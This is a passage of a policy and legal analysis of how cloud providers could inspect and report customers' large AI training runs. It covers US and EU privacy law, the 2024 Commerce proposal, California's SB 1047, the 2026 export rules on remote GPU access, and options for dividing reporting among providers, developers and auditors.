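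Shavit compares his scheme to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. That inference is reasonable only if the law requires everyone to cooperate, since an honest developer might otherwise refuse because of the cost or the risk of leaks. For training logs, the duty would also have to apply before training begins. If the government approached the tenant only after the 90-day lease had ended, the tenant could still have its weights tested in protected hardware large enough to hold them. But it could not produce a log that would pass Choi and colleagues' checks unless it had fixed the order of its data at the start and saved checkpoints during training.

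## What law and contract let a provider inspect and disclose

A provider that can measure something about a customer's work may have no legal right to measure it or disclose the result. The law raises three separate questions: whether the provider may inspect the work, whether it may disclose what it finds to a government, and whether a government may compel it to do either. In the United States, contract mostly governs inspection, and a 1986 statute governs disclosure. The Constitution limits what the government can compel, though courts have not yet settled how far.

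### What the contracts allow

Cloud contracts distinguish a customer's content, such as its code, data and weights, from information about the account. In her 2025 legal analysis, Lu describes how the three largest providers treat content:

- AWS does not access or use it without the customer's consent, "except as required" to comply with the law, and discloses it only under a law or a binding government order.
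- Microsoft denies its staff access by default and answers only valid legal process, such as a subpoena or court order. It says it gives no government its encryption keys.
- Google's terms are less explicit. It may process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, but it must also keep to its security measures, which include encryption.

All three providers also have acceptable-use policies. AWS prohibits customers from using its services "for any illegal or fraudulent activity", among other things, and reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Training a large model is not a violation, so the size of a customer's cluster would not give AWS grounds to open the customer's files. Even when Microsoft investigated a specific allegation against Israel's Ministry of Defense, it reviewed only its own business records.

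These promises do not stop a provider from counting chip-hours or reading its own power meters. The law also overrides them, as the AWS exception shows, so a contract protects a customer from inspection on the provider's own initiative and from informal government requests, but not from a statute.

Federal law adds little to the contract's limits on what a provider may inspect. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* makes it a crime to break into a communications service and obtain stored messages, but exempts conduct that the company running the service has authorised.

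Providers could rewrite their terms so that customers agree to more inspection, but they have a commercial reason not to. The US-China Business Council, whose roughly 270 members include cloud providers, told the US government that customers would not store their most sensitive data on machines whose operator could view it. The council was arguing against a reporting duty, but providers' heavy investment in confidential computing suggests that it was right about customers.

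### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act is stricter about disclosure. It forbids a company that offers computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving a government records about a customer, unless an exception applies. A government can still demand the information, but it needs stronger legal authority for more sensitive material. The levels below come from the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, but the placement of the customer's information within them is an inference.

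| Level | What it would include for the tenant | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber details | Name, address, means of payment, network addresses, session times, length and types of service | A subpoena: from a grand jury, for a trial, or from an agency that a statute authorises to issue one |
| Other records | FLOP total, power and network readings | A court order based on specific facts relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation", or a warrant |
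| Content | Training data, code, weights | A warrant; in some cases a subpoena or court order, if the government notifies the customer first |

In April 2024, BSA cited these levels in opposing the draft US rule on foreign customers' large training runs. The rule would have required providers to disclose names, payment details and network addresses, which closely match the Act's list of subscriber details, but it did not provide for subpoenas. It would also have required the estimated number of operations and information on training practices. BSA argued that each of these was either a record, which requires a court order, or content, which requires a warrant.

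A government agency with subpoena power could get a tenant's name from a cloud provider quite easily. Getting the tenant's FLOP total is much harder because it requires a court order, which a judge can issue only for a criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. The government therefore probably could not get FLOP totals routinely, even though they are far less sensitive than training data.

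A subpoena might give the government some of what it needs to calculate an upper limit on the computing power a customer used. Subscriber details include the length of service and "types of service utilized", which could perhaps cover the chip model and the lease dates. The government would then need only the number of chips, but the Act's list does not mention quantities.

Training data is the clearest case of protected content. The Act also protects material "created by means of computer processing" from what a customer uploads, a description that fits a model's weights fairly well. BSA says the government needs a warrant to obtain content. The Act's text is less strict, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needed a warrant for the contents of emails, and a careful agency would get one for training data too.

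The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2018) lists the exceptions, which let a provider tell a government about a customer if the customer consents, if disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's rights or property, or if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. A provider may also give records, but not content, to anyone other than a government. The Act would therefore let the provider give the tenant's FLOP total to a private auditor if the contract allowed it. A court might see that disclosure as a way around the Act if the auditor were only collecting the figure for an agency.

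BSA's argument has apparently never reached a court. One reasonable reply is that Congress can create a new exception to the Stored Communications Act whenever it likes. It has already done so for child sexual abuse material, which a separate law requires online services to report to a national centre. On this view, the draft rule's defect was that an agency wrote it without such an exception, which Congress could add in a sentence or two.

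Another reply is that the Act covers only services offered "to the public". Google has no outside customer to protect when Google DeepMind trains on its machines, and a data centre built for a single tenant is arguably not offered to the public either. If courts accepted this argument, the Act might not protect some of the largest training runs.

The Act also requires a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days if a government asks, and for another 90 if it asks again, while the government seeks a subpoena or order.

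### The Fourth Amendment after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to search private material. It does not restrict a private company unless the company is acting as the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about child abuse images to predict when a provider would count as an agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it compared users' files with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The law required Google to report what it found but not to search.

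By this reasoning, a duty to report large training runs that a provider already knows about would probably not make it a government agent, but a duty to inspect training data probably would. A duty to run a workload classifier falls in between. If a provider already used one to keep its clusters running, it could cite a business purpose, and one court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had such a purpose. A provider that built a classifier only because a rule required it would have a weaker argument.

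Appeals courts also disagree about what officials may do after an automated alert. Two have held that the government went beyond the company's own search when it opened material that only software had flagged, and two have held that it did not. An official who wanted to read a customer's data because a classifier had flagged the job might therefore need a warrant in California but not in Texas.

The Fourth Amendment may not apply even when the government itself obtains the information. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Lu concluded that it probably covers usage logs and the amount of compute purchased, but not encrypted content.

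She wrote before the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which narrowed the doctrine. Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's location records for phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held that this was a search even though the users had let Google collect the data. The vote was 6–3, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Court compared location records with the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* emphasises that this reasoning applies beyond location records.

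*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's conclusion about training data and weights, which resemble stored documents. Some opponents of Chatrie's claim would accept that conclusion. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot by itself create a constitutional right to privacy. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) supported the government but accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers".

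The ruling's effect on FLOP totals is less clear. Solove thinks the ruling dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine (*When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, 2026). Justice Alito, dissenting, thought a log of payments still falls "squarely within" the doctrine but found it hard to see why after this decision (quoted in Stevens & Lee, *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*).

A FLOP total is much closer to a bank record than to a record of a person's movements, because the provider generates it in the course of business and it describes a company's use of machines, not a person's private life. There is also precedent for requiring such reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to the duty to report large domestic cash transactions. Very detailed telemetry is a harder case because it may reveal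 something about a model's design.

A customer can also consent to a search, but courts disagree about whether accepting a provider's standard terms counts as consent. Lu doubts that the big cloud companies' terms would be enough, since none says that the provider will monitor content for the police. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) asks the Supreme Court to decide whether terms that let a provider review files also authorise a government search without a warrant. That case concerns an individual user, whereas the tenant has lawyers and a very large contract, so an explicit clause in that contract would be much better evidence of consent.

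### Compelled reports and compelled code

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts apply a fairly lenient test to commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects a report of a customer's name, payment details and compute use to pass this test. A report on whether a model could help with cyberattacks would require the provider to judge the model's purpose and abilities, so a court might apply a stricter test.

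Her distinction between objective figures and subjective judgements is useful, but a FLOP total doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on the utilisation the provider assumes. A rule would be easier to defend if it required providers to report chip-hours, which are a plain fact, or prescribed the assumptions for converting them into FLOP.

The best argument against Lu is that governments already require companies to report judgements confidentially. US banks, for example, must decide which transactions look suspicious and report them. The lenient test comes from a case about a lawyer's advertisements, which are very different from a confidential report to a regulator. A court might well uphold a duty to report on a model's abilities, but the provider would still lack the information to do so properly.

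A government might go further and order a provider to write software that decrypts its customers' data. Lu argues that this would be compelled speech, because courts have treated some code as expression and the software would contradict the provider's public promises about privacy. She thinks a general order would fail the strictest constitutional test, because it would expose every customer's data to find the few who might be training something dangerous.

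No court has decided whether she is right. The closest dispute came in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into an attacker's iPhone. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recounts that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could settle the question. Courts also distinguish expressive code from functional code, and a decryption tool might count as functional.

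Congress imposed a similar duty in 1994, when it required US telephone companies to build their networks so that police could carry out lawful wiretaps. But that law does not make a company decrypt calls if only the customer has the key, so requiring cloud providers to be able to inspect workloads protected by confidential computing would go well beyond it.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies, including cloud storage providers, to monitor the information they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this ban in *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), ruling that a national court could not order a social network to filter all its users' files indefinitely at its own expense.

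A rule requiring providers to scan every customer's training data would almost certainly conflict with this ban. A duty to count chip-hours probably would not, because it concerns the use of machines rather than the information stored on them. Authorities can order a provider to hand over information about a particular customer if another law gives them that power. Under the Digital Services Act, such an order may cover only information the provider has already collected to run its service and still controls. That would include billing records, but not a new analysis of the customer's workload.

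The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. A company's name and FLOP total are not normally personal data, but its employees' names, email addresses and network addresses are, and training data often contains a great deal of personal data. The provider usually handles that data on the customer's behalf and may do so only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. A US government demand does not fall under that exception, so an American provider with European customers could face conflicting duties.

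A 2016 directive on trade secrets separately protects commercial information. A provider that volunteered details of a tenant's training run could be liable for breaching its duty of confidence, but the directive permits disclosures that the law requires.

The EU has less need to ask cloud providers for information because the AI Act lets the European Commission question developers directly. The Commission can demand documents and other information needed to check compliance. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an interface or the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. Its officials must protect any trade secrets they see. These powers do not apply to a cloud company that only rented out the machines.

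### What the provider could lawfully report

If BSA is right about the Stored Communications Act, an American provider today could routinely report very little about a tenant without the tenant's consent.

| Question | Under current US law | What a new statute could change |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Consent or a subpoena | Congress could authorise a routine report, with little constitutional risk |
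| How much compute did it use? | Consent, or a court order in a criminal investigation | The same, most safely for chip-hours |
| What kind of work was it? | The same | Congress could require a report of what the provider already measures; a duty to start monitoring is riskier |
| What can the model do? | Consent to test it, or a warrant for the weights | Congress could place the duty on the developer |
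| How did the developer train it? | Consent, or a warrant for the code and data | The same |
| What safeguards does it have? | The provider may describe its own security; the rest needs consent or legal process | Congress could require reports of break-ins to the provider's own systems, and ask the developer for the rest |

The provider may describe its own security because its locks, firewalls and staff checks are not information about a customer. For questions that do involve customer information, the quickest solution is the customer's consent, which a provider could make a condition of renting a large cluster. Customers might then move to a competitor that did not require it, which is one reason a government might prefer a statute that applied to every provider.

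## What reporting rules have asked providers to know

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models, the closest the United States has come to requiring providers to know about those models. Providers already had some of the information the proposal called for, but other details would have been nearly impossible for them to find out. The rules that have taken effect since then mainly cover who the customer is and how much hardware it uses.

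### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to carry out two executive orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and move on before investigators can trace them. It called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added the reporting of AI training.

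Under the identity rules, a provider would collect names, addresses, payment details and network addresses from all prospective customers, but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. It would also have to identify each customer's beneficial owners, the people who substantially control the customer or own at least 25% of it, and keep the records for two years. The bureau estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, so the range is wide mainly because the bureau knew little about who resells cloud services.

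The AI rules applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The definition's examples included finding software flaws, choosing targets, manipulating people and spreading disinformation. Almost any language model can help a little with at least one of these, so the scope depended on technical conditions that the bureau left to later rules. The bureau said only that these conditions might include a threshold for pre-training compute. Companies commenting on the proposal could not tell which models it covered.

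The bureau took its definition of "knowledge" from export law. A company knows a fact if it is either certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true, and the government can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoids the facts. The proposal did not address whether a provider that had blocked its own access to customers' memory, as AWS says it has, would be deliberately avoiding the facts. It probably would not be, because blocking access has an ordinary security purpose, but an explicit exemption would have settled the matter.

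The proposal can be read in a way that makes the trigger much easier to apply, because the bureau wrote that it wanted reports of transactions that "could allow" a foreign customer to train such a model. A provider that leases 30,000 H100s to a foreign customer for 90 days knows that the lease could allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because the chips can perform up to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers. If the threshold had been 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider would have had to report the lease without knowing how the customer used the chips. The rule would then have covered every sufficiently large lease to a foreign customer, including those used only for inference.

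The bureau's four examples suggest a narrower reading. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces them. In three, the provider has agreed to train a particular model or to host its training, so it knows or later learns the specifications. In the fourth, an American company pays for part of an investment in a foreign firm with computing credits, and has reason to believe the firm will use them to train a covered model. None deals with a customer that rents machines without saying what it will run on them.

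A provider would have had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning that the rule covered it. A foreign reseller would report to the American provider, which would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the tenant's $130 million lease, that would be about $260 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Penalties this large would have given a provider good reason to report any customer it was unsure about.

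### What each report had to contain

Executive Order 14110 required reports to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. In its commentary, the bureau describes the reports the same way and asks whether they should include anything else. But the text of the proposed rule already had a much longer list. The table compares that list with what the provider in the running example would know if the tenant were foreign.

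| Required item | Would the provider have it? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, country of incorporation, email and phone number | Yes, though the customer supplies most of it |
| Beneficial owners, including the ultimate owner | Often not; it would have to ask, and then check the answer |
| Means and source of payment | Yes |
| Network addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access | Yes, for access through its own systems |
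| Estimated number of operations in the training run | An upper limit for the whole lease; the figure for one run only from the customer |
| Expected start and completion dates of the run | The dates of the lease; the dates of the run only from the customer |
| Training practices, including the type of accelerator | The type of accelerator; almost nothing else |
| Policies for storing model weights and controlling access to them | Its own policies, and perhaps the settings of tools it supplies; not the customer's internal rules |
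| Security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code | Incidents in its own systems; others only if the customer disclosed them |

The provider could complete most of the identity section from its own records. In the training-run section, it could confidently complete only the accelerator type. For that item, the draft asks for "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which is probably a garbled request for the chip's model name.

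The draft doesn't specify whose security policies and incidents it means. BSA took them to be the customer's, which is the natural reading because they appear under the heading "Information about the training run". If the bureau meant the provider's, a provider could have answered fairly easily.

A provider might have to report the dates and the number of operations 15 days after the contract, when a 90-day lease had barely begun, so it would be reporting the customer's plans rather than measurements. The draft nonetheless required the provider to certify that each report was "true, correct, and complete". It could honestly certify that the customer had rented 30,000 H100s, but it could only repeat what the customer told it about the run. If the plans changed, the provider would have to correct the report within 15 days of learning that it had been inaccurate when filed.

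After receiving a report, the bureau could also go beyond this list and ask about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The provider would again have 15 days to answer. BSA called this power vague and overbroad.

### What commenters said providers could know

BSA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) objected that providers could not do what the proposal asked. The coalition's members include cloud companies, web hosts and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. Both groups represent firms the rule would have regulated, so their claims need checking against other evidence.

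Industry groups had a fair complaint about the definition. The coalition pointed out that any AI model could help a criminal with something, even if only by generating phone numbers to dial, so a cautious provider would have to report every foreign customer that used AI. BSA criticised the phrase "technical parameters of concern" as imprecise and asked for a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who do not represent the industry, also recommended a compute threshold. By their reading, a model is potentially capable of helping with cyberattacks if it can write computer code, as most recent language models can.

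The coalition also claimed that providers have "no way of knowing" when customers are training an AI model. This may well have been true of small web hosts, but even in April 2024 it was too sweeping for companies that rent out large clusters. Those companies could already use billing records to rule out nearly all customers as too small for a very large training run. Classifiers have since become good at recognising training, at least on machines with up to eight GPUs.

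BSA made the more careful claim that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers use large amounts of compute for. That claim now needs qualifying, because a provider with good telemetry can probably tell training from inference in most cases. But it can't tell whether the customer is training a model to find software flaws or to write advertisements.

The objection that has held up best is that providers would struggle to judge a model's capabilities. The coalition doubted that providers had staff who could judge whether a customer's software met the bureau's technical conditions, and BSA said providers typically could not know whether a training run might lead to manipulation or misinformation. Better telemetry would not help, because somebody would have to test the model. A threshold based only on compute would have removed this difficulty, though BSA accepted that it would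 be imperfect.

The two sides also disagreed widely about the cost of identity checks. According to the coalition, the Commerce Department assumed 20 minutes and $39 per check, while a 2022 survey of banks found that a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Banks' reviews probably cover more than the proposal required, but $39 seems low for tracing the owners of a foreign company. The difference matters a great deal to a web host that signs up thousands of small customers, but even $4,500 is less than 0.01% of the value of the tenant's lease.

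The coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. That finding is relevant to the purpose of Trump's order, but much less so to AI training. A hacker may need only a few servers for a few days, whereas a company leasing tens of thousands of accelerators has to negotiate a contract and arrange a very large payment.

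BSA asked the department to carry out the two executive orders separately. Feldgoise and Dohmen's advice would have had much the same effect, since they recommended going ahead with the identity checks but delaying the reporting of AI models until allies had similar rules. They warned that the reporting could drive developers abroad, and that allies might object to American cloud companies reporting on the allies' developers to the US government.

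Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought the bureau had not explained why it wanted to monitor training in particular. The harm a model causes depends largely on how people use it, and a hacker can use an existing open model instead of training a new one, as criminals had recently done with Meta's Llama 2. They suggested that watching for the deployment of dangerous models might be more precise, if it were technically feasible. A provider would face the same obstacle with deployment, because it can't normally see which model a customer is running or for what purpose.

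### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the stated basis for the reports on AI training and for the identity checks by foreign resellers. The main identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still have finalised them, but it does not seem to have done so. AGORA still listed the whole proposal as not enacted when it collected the text in March 2025. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal's entry on the tracking site frtracker.app, showed no final rule as of February 2026.

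A second proposal, which the Bureau of Industry and Security based on other provisions of Executive Order 14110 in September 2024, lost its basis at the same time. According to Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, an American company would have had to report training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring a cluster with a fast network and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. It would then have filed quarterly updates.

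A cloud company could have applied the second trigger to its own clusters without knowing anything about its customers. At their rated peak speed, about 51,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and about 101,000 do with 16-bit numbers. The tenant's 30,000 chips are too few in either case, but if they were part of a larger cluster that reached the threshold, the provider would have had to report that cluster. The first trigger applied to whoever conducted the training run, normally the developer.

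### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have imposed duties on companies operating large computing clusters. These applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for a new model meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
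- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- log the network addresses used to reach the cluster
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the resources that the customer was using to train or run models

The bill did not require an operator to say what a model could do. Its hardest duty was to assess the customer's intention, but an operator could ask the customer and compare the answer with the size of the lease. The tenant is again hard to classify, because its lease costs more than $100 million but whether it supplies enough compute for a covered model depends on the utilisation the operator assumes.

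Keeping records for the attorney general is also less demanding than reporting every large customer. The state would have seen the records only if it asked for them, so they would have been most useful after an incident or a tip.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He mainly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, puts its duties on developers, not on cloud providers.

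### Customer checks in the 2026 export rules

In 2026 the US government addressed cloud customers again, this time through export controls. On 15 January the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule on licences for selling advanced chips abroad. For sales to China, the rule requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

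This identity check requires the recipient to find out who wants to use the chips and whether US rules prohibit that party from doing so, but not to ask what the party will train. Its weakness is that a company outside the United States carries it out, so the US government has to rely on that company's diligence.

The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 goes much further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the bureau took the position in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.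 A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer in a country to which shipping the same chips required a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new test. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

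Although this is a licensing rule, a provider has to establish the same kinds of facts to comply with it as it would for a reporting rule. Like the 2024 proposal, it depends on "knowledge". Here the provider has to know where its customer's parent company is headquartered, which it can usually find out, and how many chips it has rented out, which it already knows. The 2024 proposal would have held it responsible for knowing about a model's potential for cyberattacks.

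The same rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export classification for model weights, and adds a control based on customers and hardware.

### How many chips the November threshold covers

Total processing performance rates a chip by its peak speed and the length of the numbers it works on. The bureau adopted it as a measure for chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The official formula is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the length of the numbers in bits. Manufacturers already count each such step as two operations, so in practice:

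TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 units, so about 760 chips reach the threshold of 12,000,000. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000 units, so about 330 chips reach it.

This measure avoids two of the difficulties with counting FLOP. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its rating stays almost the same. The provider therefore doesn't need to know which format the customer uses. The provider doesn't need to know the utilisation either, because the rule counts capacity, not use. Two providers with the same chips should arrive at the same figure.

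The threshold is also very low compared with those in earlier rules. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would take more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶. The tenant's 30,000 chips amount to about 475 million units, 40 times the threshold.

Tencent's reported lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle is a real case of this kind, since Tencent is headquartered in China. If the chips are all in one data centre or in linked ones, they would pass the threshold if their average rating were above 120 units, which is less than a hundredth of an H100's rating. Morrison Foerster writes that data centres already providing this much compute to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". The firm also says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

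### Harder questions in the November rule

A provider may still have trouble with the November rule when a customer buys through a reseller or has a complicated ownership structure. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a company with the relevant headquarters, so the name on the invoice may not be enough. The provider would have to find out who ultimately owns the customer or uses the compute. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this was the hardest part of the 2024 identity checks. It said that providers rarely, if ever, ask for beneficial owners and that many customers regard the information as commercially sensitive.

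The method of adding up capacity could also cause disputes. The rule counts data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve the affected customers from the rest. It also lists aggregation as a key issue for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to compute for "companies" with the relevant headquarters, whereas Wiley refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s in one data centre, each would have about 1.6 million units, far below the threshold, but together they would have about 15.8 million.

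The rule may also require providers to know something about the customer's work. Morrison Foerster mentions a "commercial recommender exception". Recommender systems choose which videos or products to show people. If the exception depends on the customer using the chips for that purpose, a provider relying on it would have to know what the customer runs. The provider could ask for a declaration, but checking it would be difficult, because the published classifier experiments have not tested whether telemetry can distinguish training a recommender from training a language model.

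### Which rules need a judgement about the model

| Rule | Status | Facts about the customer | Quantity | Judgement about a model or its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Not finalised | Identity, owners and payment of foreign customers | Estimated operations in the run | Whether the model could help with cyberattacks; training and security practices |
| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Basis revoked in January 2025 | None | Cluster capacity, or operations in the company's own training run | None to trigger a report |
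| SB 1047, cluster operators | Vetoed in September 2024 | Identity, payment and business purpose | Enough compute to train a covered model | Whether the customer intends to train one |
| Chip-export rule, January 2026 | Final rule | Whether US rules prohibit the remote user | No threshold in the customer check | None in the customer check |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | In force since 19 November 2026 | Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Possibly the kind of work, under the exception for recommenders |

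The two rules that took effect deal almost entirely with identity and quantity, but the others failed for reasons other than the demands they placed on providers. A new president revoked the order behind both Commerce proposals, and the September 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report only on hardware they owned. Newsom objected to SB 1047's focus on large models, not to its duties for cluster operators.

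Rules based on identity and quantity are easier for providers to follow, but they give a government much less information about AI. The November rule would apply to a tenant headquartered in Shenzhen even if it ran only a harmless translation service, while the rule's test for remote access would not apply to a tenant headquartered in Toronto, with no parent company elsewhere, even if it trained a dangerous model.

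## Ways to divide reporting among developers, providers and auditors

A provider can report who rents its chips and how many. A government that also wants to know about the model has to ask the developer or someone who has tested it. The government could make the provider collect and report everything, or split the reporting between provider and developer. It could let the developer notify it directly and have the provider check only that a notice exists. Or it could have outsiders test the model, and use the provider's records to look for undeclared training runs.

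To compare these designs, suppose a rule imposes duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer rents about 9,700 H100s for 90 days, declares one model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and describes its safeguards as strong. The provider can calculate from its billing records that the chips could have performed up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model might be over the threshold. The safeguards are in fact weak enough that a competent tester would get past them in a day.

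| Design | Who supplies the facts | Who checks them | Would anyone notice the compute gap? | Would anyone notice the weak safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider reports everything | The provider, which copies much of it from the customer | The provider | The provider might; the government might not | No |
| Split report | The provider for identity and compute, the developer for the rest | The government, by comparing the two | Yes | No |
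| Notice or certificate | The developer | The provider checks only that the document exists | No | No |
| Outside examination | The developer gives access to the model; the provider supplies usage records | Auditors or a government institute | Yes, if someone compares the records with the declaration | Probably |

### The provider reports everything

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal came closest to a design in which cloud providers report to the government. One advantage of this design is that the government deals with a small number of companies, which it can reach even when the developer is in another country.

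In the invented case, the provider has both the customer's figure and its own upper limit, so it could easily notice the gap, but the government might never hear of it. If a reporting form had a field for the operations used in the training run, the provider would probably enter the customer's 8 × 10²⁵, because it has no other figure for that run. It would also copy the customer's description of its safeguards. If the customer lied, the provider would pass the lie to the government under its own signature, and officials might trust it more than they should because two companies appeared to vouch for it.

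The penalties for a false report would fall on the provider, although only the customer knows most of the facts. A cautious provider would therefore ask every large customer intrusive questions. Small providers would find this hardest. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks. The estimate comes from an opponent of the rule and may be high, but it covers only identity checks, which are the easiest part of the report.

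Stored customer records are also a target for thieves. BSA wanted to cut the 2024 proposal's two-year retention period to a maximum of 90 days. This would better protect customers' privacy, but if a whistle-blower reported an undeclared training run four months after the customer left, the provider might no longer have the records. For the few customers who rent thousands of accelerators, keeping records for two years seems worth the risk.

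### The provider and the developer each report what they know

Egan and Heim propose that providers keep records on customers above a compute threshold and report the high-risk ones. Heim and colleagues say such duties would complement rules for developers rather than replace them. These duties would also cover domestic customers, whom Executive Order 14110 left out of its reporting requirement for providers. The developer would report separately on its model's capabilities, training and safeguards.

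The government could then compare the two accounts. In the invented case, the gap between the developer's 8 × 10²⁵ and the provider's 1.5 × 10²⁶ is weak evidence of a lie, because the provider's figure assumes that every chip ran at its peak 8-bit speed for the full 90 days. The declared run would have needed 53% of that speed, which is more than the 34% or 50% utilisation that estimates usually assume. To pass 10²⁶, the developer would have needed 67%. The government should ask about the gap, but it should expect an innocent explanation.

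An upper limit can also only show that a developer claimed more operations than its chips could perform, whereas a developer near a threshold has a reason to claim fewer than it used. To detect an understated claim, the government needs the provider's measurements of how fast the chips ran relative to their peak speed. If they averaged 55% of peak, they performed about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits the declaration well. At 70%, they performed 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have to account for another 2.5 × 10²⁵.

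Nobody would notice the weak safeguards, because the government would have only the developer's description of them. Splitting the report makes it riskier for the developer to lie about how much compute it used, but not about the model's capabilities or safeguards.

This design is much easier on small providers. One with fewer than about 6,500 H100s could not host a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days even at peak 8-bit speed, so the rule could exempt it. If the government wanted reports starting at a tenth of the threshold, so it could add up work from several providers, only those with fewer than about 650 chips would be exempt. The government would also need enough staff to read the reports. Feldgoise and Dohmen warn that a threshold set too low would flag more models than officials could feasibly review.

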